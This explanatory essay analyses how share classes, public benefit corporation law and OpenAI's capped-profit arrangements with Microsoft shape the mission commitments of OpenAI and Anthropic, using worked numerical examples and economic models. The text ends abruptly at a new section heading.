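# Ownership and profit-sharing structures in AI companies and their effect on mission commitments

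## What does it mean to own part of an AI company?

Two of the leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence have unusual ownership structures. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and holds a large block of its shares. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a trust with no financial stake in the company the power to elect most of its directors. Each company has made a mission commitment, a stated promise to serve a public purpose even at a cost to profit. In both cases, the purpose is roughly that AI should benefit humanity. Each has also taken very large sums from investors who want a return. How a company divides profits and votes among these parties largely determines whether the promise constrains what the company does.

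### Profits and votes

A share combines two kinds of rights. Economic rights are claims on a company's profits, its dividends (the part of profit it pays out to shareholders) and the price if someone buys the whole business. Control rights are powers over the company's decisions, such as electing directors, approving a merger or changing the charter, the founding document that a company files with the state. American company law lets founders separate the two, so a holder of 30% of the shares does not necessarily get both 30% of the dividends and 30% of the votes, though most people assume so.

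Tern Labs, an invented AI developer, has 100 ordinary shares, of which an investment fund owns 90 and the founder owns 10. The founder also owns one special share, which earns nothing but carries 60% of all votes. The ordinary shares split the other 40%. If Tern pays out $50 million, the fund receives $45 million and the founder receives $5 million. At the annual meeting, though, the fund casts 36% of the votes (90% of 40%) and the founder casts 64%.

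Suppose Tern's engineers want three more months to test a model, and the delay would cost shareholders $100 million. The fund would bear $90 million of that but could not prevent the delay. The founder, who elects the board that decides, would bear only $10 million. This may protect the mission, but only if the founder cares about it, because the founder would also bear only a tenth of the losses from a careless decision. Scholars whose work Fortune (2026) covered call a version of this the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The scholars worry that such guardians may harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they intend.

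Tern's special share has real counterparts. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document offering the company's shares to the public, lists three classes of stock that can vote but earn nothing, and one that earns money but ordinarily can't vote.

### Common stock, preferred stock and staff awards

A class is a group of shares with identical rights, and the basic class is common stock. Its holders have the residual claim, the right to whatever is left after the company has paid everyone else. Investors in young companies usually buy preferred stock, which is paid before common stock in the waterfall, the agreed order of payments. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for preferred stock equal to 20% of a company. When the company is sold, the investor can either take the $100 million back first or convert to common stock. If the company sells for $150 million,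 the investor takes $100 million and the common holders share the remaining $50 million. If it sells for $1 billion, the investor converts and takes $200 million. Preferred holders often also negotiate vetoes over decisions such as a sale, so a modest stake can give an investor more control than its percentage alone would.

Employees often start with an award that can later become shares. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price set when the option is granted. If that price is $10, the option yields $30 when the share is worth $40 and nothing when it is worth $8. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give the employee a share once they have stayed for an agreed period and, at many private companies, once the company has also gone public or been sold. An RSU keeps some value unless the shares become worthless. Neither award carries a vote until it becomes stock.

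### Dilution, tender offers and listings

A company that needs money can sell new shares, and each existing holder's percentage then falls. That fall is dilution. If Tern sells 25 new ordinary shares to a newcomer, the stakes change like this:

| Holder | Profits before | Votes before | Profits after | Votes after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fund | 90% | 36% | 72% | 28.8% |
| Founder | 10% | 64% | 8% | 63.2% |
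| Newcomer | none | none | 20% | 8% |

This need not make anyone poorer. If Tern was worth $1 billion beforehand and the newcomer paid $250 million, the fund now owns 72% of $1.25 billion, which is still $900 million. But the special share keeps the founder's voting power almost unchanged while everyone's percentage of the economic ownership shrinks. A holder without that protection, whether a charity or a fund, loses influence every time the company raises money.

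Shares can also change hands without the company raising money. In a tender offer, a private company arranges for staff or early holders to sell shares to chosen buyers at a set price, usually up to a limit. The company issues no new stock, so the sale doesn't dilute existing shareholders. Staff get cash for their shares years before any listing, and the company keeps a say over who becomes a shareholder.

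A stock market listing lets anyone buy a company's shares. In an initial public offering (IPO), the company usually sells new shares, and earlier holders may sell some of theirs. In Anthropic's IPO of November 2026, the company sold about 956 million shares and earlier holders sold the rest of the 980 million on offer. The price was $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, in Hürriyet Daily News. That is roughly $79 billion for Anthropic and $2 billion for the other sellers. The price and valuation imply about 18 billion shares in all, so the new ones diluted existing holders by only about 5%. A holder with 10% before the offering would have had about 9.5% afterward.

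CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

After a company lists its shares, the share price responds to how investors judge its decisions. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that if managers make choices for safety that reduce profits, the share price will react and investors will have reasons to pressure them. Tern's founder would feel that pressure even with 63% of the votes, because a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of the staff's shares.

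### Why a charity can own a company

An American nonprofit may earn a profit but may not distribute it to the people who run it. For charities, section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code bars any part of the net earnings from benefiting a private shareholder or individual. A charity can pay reasonable salaries, but it must use any surplus for its charitable purpose. Because stock is a claim on profit, a charity has none to sell and must rely on gifts, loans and its own earnings, which is a severe limit for an organisation that needs billions of dollars.

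The rule restricts what leaves the charity but barely limits what the charity may own. It can hold shares in a for-profit company much as it can hold a building. The company sells other shares to investors and pays them dividends as usual, while the dividends on the charity's shares go to the charity and its purpose. Tax law generally stops a private foundation (typically a charity funded by one family or company) and its insiders from holding more than 20% of a business's voting stock, but it sets no such limit for public charities.

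A nonprofit can both own shares in a company and pick its board. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* reported that under OpenAI's 2025 plan, the nonprofit board would remain "the ultimate boss" and also receive a large stake. A charity also answers to a public official. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said at the time that she would review whether the plan fit OpenAI's charitable purpose and left the nonprofit in appropriate control.

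### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies with a public purpose in their charters. The Delaware General Assembly created this form in 2013. A charter commits a company to its purpose more firmly than a slogan does. Google printed its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, as Ortutay (2026) recalled in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, but the motto was not binding.

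Being a public benefit corporation (PBC) changes what a company's directors may consider. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter in 2022. Its directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that, in Gadinis's view, refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. The directors of a PBC could have weighed other considerations against the price.

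The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter defines that benefit as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity. The statute does not assign weights to these interests or rank the mission above profit. The bar for satisfying the duty is low, since a decision need only be informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless the charter provides otherwise, the rules on directors' personal liability do not treat a director who fails to strike the balance, but has no conflict of interest, as having acted disloyally or in bad faith.

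In practice, the law mostly permits a board to favour the mission and does little to compel it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the form as one that "allows" a board to pursue both ends, and the trust as Anthropic's supplement to that form.

Only large shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. The people affected cannot, because the statute says directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. Ordinary corporations have no such minimum for suits that shareholders bring on the company's behalf, according to the open casebook H2O. In a private PBC worth $1.25 trillion, the minimum is about $25 billion worth of stock, while in Anthropic after its listing it is $2 million, or about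 24,000 shares at the offer price. Going public thus gave many more shareholders standing to sue, whether they think the board has neglected the mission or profit.

Reporting requirements for a PBC are light. At least every two years, it must give its stockholders a statement with the objectives the board has set for the public benefit, the standards the board has chosen to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or get an outside certification unless its own charter or bylaws require it.

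Dropping public benefit corporation (PBC) status is no harder than making most other changes to a charter. The subchapter sets no special vote for it, so the general corporation law applies. The board proposes an amendment, and holders of a majority of the voting power must approve it, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had a section that required a two-thirds vote to give up the status and provided appraisal rights, which let dissenting shareholders demand cash for their stock. Lawmakers had replaced that section by the time of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). Tern's founder, with 64% of the votes and a friendly board, could drop PBC status today but would have fallen just short under the old rule.

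### Why AI makes the question sharp

Listed PBCs provide little precedent. Ortutay names Warby Parker (eyewear), Lemonade (insurance) and Veeva Systems (software) among the few that exist, all far smaller than the AI developers. None has needed money on the same scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $141 billion raised by October 2026 and roughly $800 billion in commitments for computing power. OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion more in December, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Investors who supply such sums can ask for changes in return. Axios reported in 2025 that tens of billions of dollars of OpenAI's funding depended on the company completing a restructuring by set dates.

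Developers also warn these investors that profits may be delayed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the day of the listing that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, and would not give in to business pressure. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that PBC status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thought the prospectus played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal business.

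Outsiders can't easily judge the motives behind a company's gestures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's stock market listing on hold in September 2026. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, Revell (2026) reported that the reason was safety and alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. By December, OpenAI had also cut its fundraising target because investors showed less interest than it had expected, and it is unclear how much of the delay was due to principle.

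### Four tests

Ownership and profit-sharing structures are easier to judge than gestures because they are recorded in documents. Four questions help determine whether a structure makes a company's mission clearer and firmer or vaguer and weaker.

A good ownership structure lets a reader work out in dollars who gets paid when profits rise, as with Tern's $45 million and $5 million. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status alone doesn't help with this because, as Axios noted, it puts no limit on what investors can make. OpenAI's early profit cap did limit investors' returns.

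The second question is who decides when profit and mission conflict. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly", and until then almost any arrangement looks sound. The answer depends on who can appoint and remove directors. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic warned investors that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace its directors and managers. That is a risk for investors, but it protects the mission as long as the insiders stay faithful to it. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, who said that the trust and the founders together hold the real power over governance, and that outsiders can only decide whether to trust them to weigh society's interests properly.

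The strength of an owner's rights also depends on who can change the terms. A promise that a simple majority can delete protects less than one that needs several independent consents. Even a company's stated purpose can be amended. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 charter included the phrase "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions dropped, though the edit may be harmless.

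Last, a company's legal form affects how much outsiders can check. A nonprofit must file public documents with the US tax authority every year, as Willison notes, but a PBC need not. Anthropic's early charters came to light because one person requested copies from Delaware and shared them. Listing on the stock market helps, and Gadinis expects much more information to emerge as investors ask questions and the company answers them. However, this disclosure serves people deciding whether to buy the stock. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus deal with risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains very little on the risks to everyone else.

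## How did OpenAI's profit cap divide the money?

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a charity in December 2015. It relied at first on donations, including about $38 million from Musk. By 2017 the founders worried that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a person at most kinds of thinking, would take far more capital than donors could supply. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers recounted this history in a January 2026 ruling on Musk's lawsuit against the company (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). The ruling is also the best public record of what OpenAI promised Microsoft, its largest investor.

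In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit company under the charity and limited how much investors could ever take out of it. The best-known limit, 100 times the sum invested, applied only to the first round of investors, and later investors negotiated their own limits.

### The 2019 partnership

The new company, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership, a business in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners share the profits without managing anything. The nonprofit was the general partner and kept control through a separate management company, OpenAI GP. Investors and staff were limited partners. Raines explained in *OpenAI isn't selling equity* that the investors owned no shares. They had a right to part of any future profits instead.

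OpenAI (2019) announced on March 11 that each limited partner would agree to a cap on its returns in advance, and that any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit. For the first round, the cap was 100 times the investment, so a fund that put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Investors in that round included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples, since the venture would be further along and less risky by then.

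The charity thus held the residual claim, which in an ordinary company belongs to the common shareholders. In exchange, it would be paid last, after everyone whose returns were capped.

Investors and staff also signed agreements that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. (The Charter is a published statement of principles, not a corporate charter.) Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including every decision about payouts. First-round investors, whose returns were capped at 100 times their investment, therefore had no guaranteed minimum return.

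OpenAI warned investors in purple boxes at the top of their paperwork that its mission came before profit. The operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, which later replaced OpenAI LP as the investors' vehicle, advised them to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". It warned that they could lose everything and that it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. The company could reinvest all its cash and had no obligation ever to make a profit. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that objected to OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the underlying clause, which gives the duty to the mission "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

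Microsoft, the largest investor, probably didn't think of itself as a donor. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman Day 9* (2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that his responsibility was to Microsoft's shareholders and that the company had negotiated the best deal it could get. The warning probably mattered more as a legal defence, because an investor who had signed it would struggle to sue over a decision that served the mission and lost money.

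### What a cap leaves over

The amount that reaches the nonprofit depends on the total dollar value of all the caps, which nobody can calculate from the multiples alone. In a hypothetical company, one investor puts in $1 billion with a cap of 100 times that amount, and another puts in $10 billion with a cap of 10 times. Each can receive up to $100 billion, so the caps total $200 billion.

If this company eventually has $150 billion to distribute, the investors take all of it and the nonprofit receives nothing. If it has $500 billion, the investors take $200 billion and the nonprofit receives $300 billion, or 60%. If it has $2 trillion, the nonprofit receives 90%. The nonprofit receives money only after the investors have taken $200 billion, so it could get nothing even if the company is very successful.

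The second investor accepted a multiple one-tenth the size of the first investor's but put in ten times as much money, so their claims are equal. If each new investor brings much more money than the last, a falling multiple is a poor guide to how much is left for the nonprofit.

### The caps OpenAI agreed

That is roughly what happened with Microsoft. Gonzalez Rogers set out the terms of its three main investments as undisputed facts:

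| Date | Microsoft invested | Cap | Multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7 |

OpenAI lowered the cap multiple in later deals, as it had said it would. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to single digits, which is consistent with the multiple on the March investment. The third deal tied for the lowest multiple, but it added three times as much as the first deal to the claims that rank ahead of the nonprofit's.

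In a January 2023 memo to the board, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected the same total, a $92 billion return on the $13 billion, GeekWire reported from the 2026 trial. The contracts called this figure a "target redemption amount", which was in practice the cap. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called it "not bad", Nadella replied that Molo should also write down "zero" or "negative", because Microsoft might have lost its whole investment.

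The ruling puts the combined cap for all holders "north of $250 billion", which OpenAI had to pay out before the nonprofit received any residual. The judge gives this figure in her account of 2019, but two of Microsoft's three caps did not exist then, so it more likely describes the position after 2023. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, put the total under the 2023 agreement at $275 billion, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. The financial columnist Matt Levine had estimated about $272 billion from outside the company, a figure that thezvi repeats in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

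Of the $275 billion, Microsoft's share was $92 billion. Sources describe another $150 billion differently. Fortune (2023), working from leaked documents, described it as the limit for venture capitalists who were buying employees' stakes in a tender offer. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, a secondary digest of the court filings, assigns it to Aestas, the company through which employees held their interests. Both could be right if the venture capitalists were buying into Aestas. The nonprofit had a capped stake of $6.08 billion. The remaining $27 billion or so presumably belonged to first-round investors and a few others.

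Besides its residual claim, the nonprofit held a capped stake based on the intellectual property it had contributed, which the agreement valued at $60.8 million. The cap was 100 times that amount, the same multiple as the first investors'. The stake is odd because, by OpenAI's own testimony, the nonprofit had handed over "substantially all" of its intellectual property, and its whole staff had moved too. Schizer pointed out that the nonprofit would get only about 2.2% of the first $275 billion while Microsoft got 15 times as much, and asked whether Microsoft had really contributed 15 times as much.

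His comparison is fair for any outcome below $275 billion. The nonprofit took everything above that, and OpenAI had said in 2019 that it expected to create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe investors and staff. Even ten times $275 billion is $2.75 trillion. No court decided whether the bargain was fair for a charity. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims.

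### Caps that grow

Under the 2023 agreement, the $60 billion cap in the table rose by 20% a year from January 2025. Press reports in 2023 had mentioned such a rise, and the ruling confirms it for Microsoft's largest investment.

At 20% a year, Microsoft's $60 billion cap would have grown to $124 billion after four increases and $372 billion after ten. Reporters who heard the January 2023 memo discussed in court understood the increase to apply to the whole $92 billion, with an adjustment for inflation as well. On that reading, the cap would have passed $190 billion after four increases and $569 billion after ten. The ruling is probably more reliable because it describes each investment agreement separately, and it ties the increase only to the $10 billion investment.

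In the invented company, suppose that the second investor's cap grows in this way and the first investor's stays fixed. The company still has $500 billion to distribute, and only the date changes:

| Increases so far | Second investor's cap | Both caps together | Left for the nonprofit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $100 billion | $200 billion | $300 billion |
| 4 | $207 billion | $307 billion | $193 billion |
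| 8 | $430 billion | $530 billion | Nothing |
| 10 | $619 billion | $719 billion | Nothing |

Under the 2019 terms, as OpenAI announced them, the board could postpone payouts indefinitely without increasing anyone's claim. With a growing cap, each year of delay moved money from the charity to the investor, unless the company's value grew fast enough to compensate. Schizer also said at the trial that the yearly increases would come out of the nonprofit's residual.

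Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, asked how anyone could know that the 100-times cap would not later become 1,000 times. The question was reasonable because OpenAI had said in its announcement that it might update the structure as the world changed. If the 20% annual increase also applied to first-round investors, as some of the 2023 coverage implied, their cap would have passed 1,000 times at the thirteenth increase, in January 2037.

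### Microsoft's place in the waterfall

A cap limits the total a holder can receive, while the waterfall determines how soon the holder receives it. The evidence for the waterfall is weaker because the percentages come from press reports of January 2023, which relied on leaked documents and unnamed sources. Those reports also put Microsoft's cap at $92 billion, a figure that came out in court more than three years later, which is a reason to take the rest of their reporting seriously.

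Fortune's *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up* (2023) reported that the first money would repay "first close partners" what they had put in. Fortune could not establish who they were, though they may have been Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's foundation. Microsoft would then take 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, and 49% after that until it reached the cap, when its stake would pass to the nonprofit. *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* (Mathews and Kahn, 2023) relayed a report by the news site Semafor that, during the 49% stage, other investors would take another 49% and the nonprofit 2%. That 2% is close to Schizer's 2.2% and is probably the same capped stake.

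The calculations below use these shares to estimate how much profit OpenAI would have had to pay out. They leave out the first repayment and the yearly increases. They also assume the $92 billion includes the original $13 billion, as the ruling suggests, although Fortune's wording could mean that the $92 billion is in addition to it.

| Stage | OpenAI pays out | Microsoft gets | Everyone else gets |
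| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft takes 75% | $17.3 billion | $13 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Microsoft takes 49% | $161.2 billion | $79 billion | $82.2 billion, with $3.2 billion of it for the nonprofit |
| Total | $178.6 billion | $92 billion | $86.6 billion |

The accounts disagree about when Microsoft's stake would then pass to the nonprofit. Fortune reported that it would pass at once, so the nonprofit would start collecting 49% of profits after about $179 billion had been paid out. The ruling and Schizer's testimony indicate that the nonprofit would have to wait until every holder reached its cap, so it would collect only its small capped share until the total passed $250 billion or more. If OpenAI paid out exactly $250 billion, the nonprofit would receive about $35 billion less under the later transfer. The later transfer is more likely, because the ruling draws on OpenAI's own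 sworn testimony on this point.

These payouts were a distant prospect in 2023. According to the leaked documents, OpenAI lost more than $508 million in 2022, and in 2024 Raines cited a forecast that it would lose up to $5 billion that year. The caps grew whether or not there were profits. A 20% increase on $60 billion is $12 billion, so even with Microsoft taking 75% of payouts, OpenAI would have had to pay out $16 billion in a year to stop the unpaid part of Microsoft's claim from growing.

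The caps also did not cover everything Microsoft earned from OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra lists payments for Microsoft's Azure cloud service alongside its profit share and the return on its investment. OpenAI paid for cloud services as a cost, before there was any profit to divide, so a limit on profits did not apply to those payments.

### What outsiders could not know

While the caps were in force, hardly anyone outside the deals could have calculated them in dollars. OpenAI had announced a multiple for the first round but not the amount invested. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps and that OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's.

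Applying the well-known multiple of 100 to Microsoft's first $1 billion would give a cap of $100 billion, five times the real one. For the full $13 billion, it would give $1.3 trillion, when the actual cap was $92 billion. Secrecy about the real caps therefore made OpenAI look more generous to investors than it was. But it also hid the total payable before the nonprofit's share and the size of the nonprofit's own capped stake. OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge the yearly increase in the cap when the press reported it.

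Musk does not seem to have known much more, although he had funded a good part of the charity's early work. Altman sent him a draft term sheet in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the specifics of the cap or informed him that nearly all the nonprofit's assets had moved to the new company.

The January 2023 leak made dollar figures public, but OpenAI declined to comment on them and Microsoft did not respond. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that Microsoft's planning documents came out in court on May 11, 2026. OpenAI had already announced a new structure on October 28, 2025, according to its *Our structure*, and the accompanying deal with Microsoft had removed the caps on Microsoft's returns.

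## Does capping profit protect a mission?

While its profit caps were in force, OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that limiting returns removed its incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. It also described the caps as a way to share the benefits with society. Economists who study nonprofits suggest another reason to limit profit, which is that people who give it up are easier to trust.

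### The case for a cap

The safety argument for capping profit is that it reduces the incentive to take dangerous risks. Suppose that rushing a model to market adds a one-in-twenty chance that a company becomes worth $4 trillion. An ordinary shareholder with 10% of the company gains an average of $20 billion from the rush, while a shareholder with the same stake and a $20 billion cap gains an average of at most $1 billion. The danger to everyone else is the same, so the capped shareholder has much less reason to accept it. Altman made this argument in an interview transcribed by CEO Interviews, saying that OpenAI's unusual structure meant it did not have the "incentive to capture unlimited value" and that he worried about people who did.

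In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss (2026) explains that the case for profit caps assumes investors and staff will give up some money to protect other people, but only up to a point. A cap may keep the amount they would have to give up below that point. This works only if they care mainly about the money that the cap limits, and if the cap has no side effects that cancel the benefit. Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, doubts that either condition usually holds.

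The argument about sharing gains depends on how large they could become. The economist Anton Korinek estimated that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion worldwide. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in his newsletter, calculated that OpenAI would be worth $30.9 trillion on Korinek's assumptions about its share. Caps of $275 billion would be less than 1% of that, and the nonprofit would own the rest. Mowshowitz argued in *The Mask Comes Off* that most of OpenAI's value lay in such extreme outcomes, so the nonprofit held the most valuable claim. These figures are very speculative. A reader of the essay objected that profits might not exist in a world that AI had changed so much.

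### Why giving up profit can earn trust

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained nonprofits by what he called contract failure, which occurs when people can't easily check what they paid for. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the examples of famine relief abroad, where a donor can't easily see whether the food arrived, and nursing care, where a family can't watch the nurse all day. The owner of an ordinary company could cut corners and keep the savings, but people who run a nonprofit aren't allowed to keep them, so they have less reason to cheat. Safety work at an AI company is similar, since outsiders can't easily tell how carefully a developer tested a model.

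Glaeser and Shleifer's *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001) turned this idea into a model in which even a selfish founder may choose to run a nonprofit. The founder first picks the legal form. Customers then pay a price based on the quality they expect, and the founder decides afterward how good to make the product. No court can enforce the quality. Cutting corners saves money but troubles the founder's conscience or harms their reputation. The founder of a for-profit company takes the savings as cash, while the founder of a nonprofit can enjoy them only as perks, such as better offices or shorter days, which are worth less than cash.

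A for-profit founder improves quality until the cost of a little more, c′(q), equals b, the harm to the founder's conscience and reputation from leaving it out. A nonprofit founder values each dollar of surplus at only d, which is less than 1, and so stops when d × c′(q) = b, or c′(q) = b/d. Because b/d is larger than b and each improvement costs more than the last, the nonprofit ends up with higher quality.

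In a hypothetical care home, families would pay $100,000 a year for perfect care, which scores 10, and $10,000 less for each point by which they expect it to fall short. For reasons of conscience and reputation, the founder minds each missing point as much as losing $4,000. Raising quality from 4 to 5 costs $4,500. A for-profit founder could keep that $4,500 as cash, so doesn't make the improvement. A nonprofit founder could take it only as perks, which are worth 80 cents on the dollar to them, or $3,600 in total. That is less than $4,000, so the nonprofit founder makes the improvement.

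| | For-profit | Nonprofit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 4 | 5 |
| Price | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of care | $8,000 | $12,500 |
| Surplus | $32,000 | $37,500 |
| What the surplus is worth to the founder | $32,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost to conscience and reputation | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Founder's net benefit | $8,000 | $10,000 |

The nonprofit founder does better because families expect better care and pay more for it. But if families would pay $200,000 for perfect care, the for-profit founder does better, with a net benefit of $108,000 compared with $90,000 for the nonprofit founder. Glaeser and Shleifer therefore predict that very profitable firms will rarely be nonprofits. By this reasoning, a company that hopes to earn trillions has the most to lose from promising to limit its profit.

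The nonprofit form can also reassure donors and recruits. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that it may signal a founder who cares more about quality than money. They also argue that employees are more willing to build skills useful only to one employer if that employer gains little from later cutting their pay. In their model, a general gift changes the founder's choice of quality at a nonprofit but not at a for-profit company, because the nonprofit's founder already has plenty of perks and values additional ones less.

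A profit cap is a weaker commitment than nonprofit status. In the model, a holder keeps every dollar saved by cutting corners (d = 1) until reaching the cap, and then gains nothing from further savings (d = 0). The cap therefore reduces the incentive to cut corners only for holders who expect to reach it.

The theory has critics even when it is applied to full nonprofits. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and argues that it is a mistake to compare what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating. Glaeser and Shleifer do assume that cheating does the same harm to both founders' conscience and reputation. If each missing point of quality cost the nonprofit founder in the example only $3,000, perhaps because nobody was watching, quality would fall to 3.75, below the for-profit's 4. As SIOE, a society of institutional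 economists, explained, a nonprofit also has less reason to keep its costs down, so it is the better choice only if this waste is smaller than the benefit of less cheating.

### Cautious investors and a gambling charity

A cap also changes how investors and the nonprofit view risk. Investors receive all payouts up to the total of their caps, and the nonprofit receives anything above that.

The investors' position resembles a loan. A lender who is owed $200 billion gets that amount, or whatever the company has if it can't pay in full, but never more. The nonprofit's position resembles a call option, like the stock options companies give their staff. It pays off only above a set price, and its holder loses nothing more however far the price falls. In *Matt Levine, in a hypothetical*, Willison quoted Levine's comic version of the loan comparison, in which OpenAI's board pays investors their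 capped return, tells them "bye" and goes back to working for humanity.

Suppose the investors' caps total $200 billion and the company must choose between two plans. A safe plan yields $200 billion for certain, all of which goes to the investors. A risky plan has even odds of yielding $400 billion or nothing. If it succeeds, the investors and the nonprofit get $200 billion each, so each gets $100 billion on average. Both plans yield $200 billion on average, but the risky one shifts $100 billion of that from the investors to the nonprofit.

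The nonprofit would gain even from a much worse gamble. If the risky plan had only a one-in-ten chance of success, its average value would fall to $40 billion, but the nonprofit would still expect $20 billion instead of nothing. Finance scholars call the same problem in indebted companies asset substitution. Shareholders take bigger risks because lenders would bear much of the loss.

The size of the effect depends on how close the company is to the caps. This table compares a certain outcome with an even chance of doubling it or losing everything:

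| Certain outcome | Investors, if certain | Investors, if they gamble | Nonprofit, if certain | Nonprofit, if they gamble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $200 billion | $200 billion | $100 billion | Nothing | $100 billion |
| $1 trillion | $200 billion | $100 billion | $800 billion | $900 billion |

At $50 billion, the cap has no effect, so the investors have the same incentives as ordinary shareholders. At $200 billion, the investors and the nonprofit want opposite things. At $1 trillion, the nonprofit still gains from the gamble on average, but most charities would probably refuse to risk $800 billion for an average gain of only an eighth.

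OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company and had the claim to profits above the cap, which gave it a financial incentive to take risks. The cap made investors cautious, but they had no formal power over decisions. If the directors had cared only about money, the cap would have worked against safety.

But a charity's directors have other duties. *The Mask Comes Off* quotes Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, as saying that when a nonprofit and a for-profit company in a joint venture conflict, the charitable purpose must always take priority. The directors don't receive the nonprofit's money, and at OpenAI those with financial stakes in the company couldn't vote on such conflicts. Harms that don't appear in the payouts also matter to the mission. The risky plan has an even chance of failing, so if failure would do more than $200 billion of harm to the public, the expected harm exceeds the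 nonprofit's expected gain of $100 billion.

The incentive matters more when failure would bankrupt the company without causing a disaster for outsiders. It also matters when directors sincerely believe that the mission needs more money or that the world is safer if their company wins, because a duty to the mission wouldn't then stop them from taking the gamble.

Ordinary shares remove this conflict. The OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the company after the recapitalization. In the $200 billion example, a 26% shareholder expects $52 billion from either plan and has no financial reason to prefer one. OpenAI described the new arrangement as "aligning long-term incentives", and it also ended the investors' caution, since they now gain from every extra dollar. The Foundation kept a smaller option-like claim, a warrant that gives it more shares only if the share price rises more than tenfold over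 15 years.

### Financial caution can hurt safety

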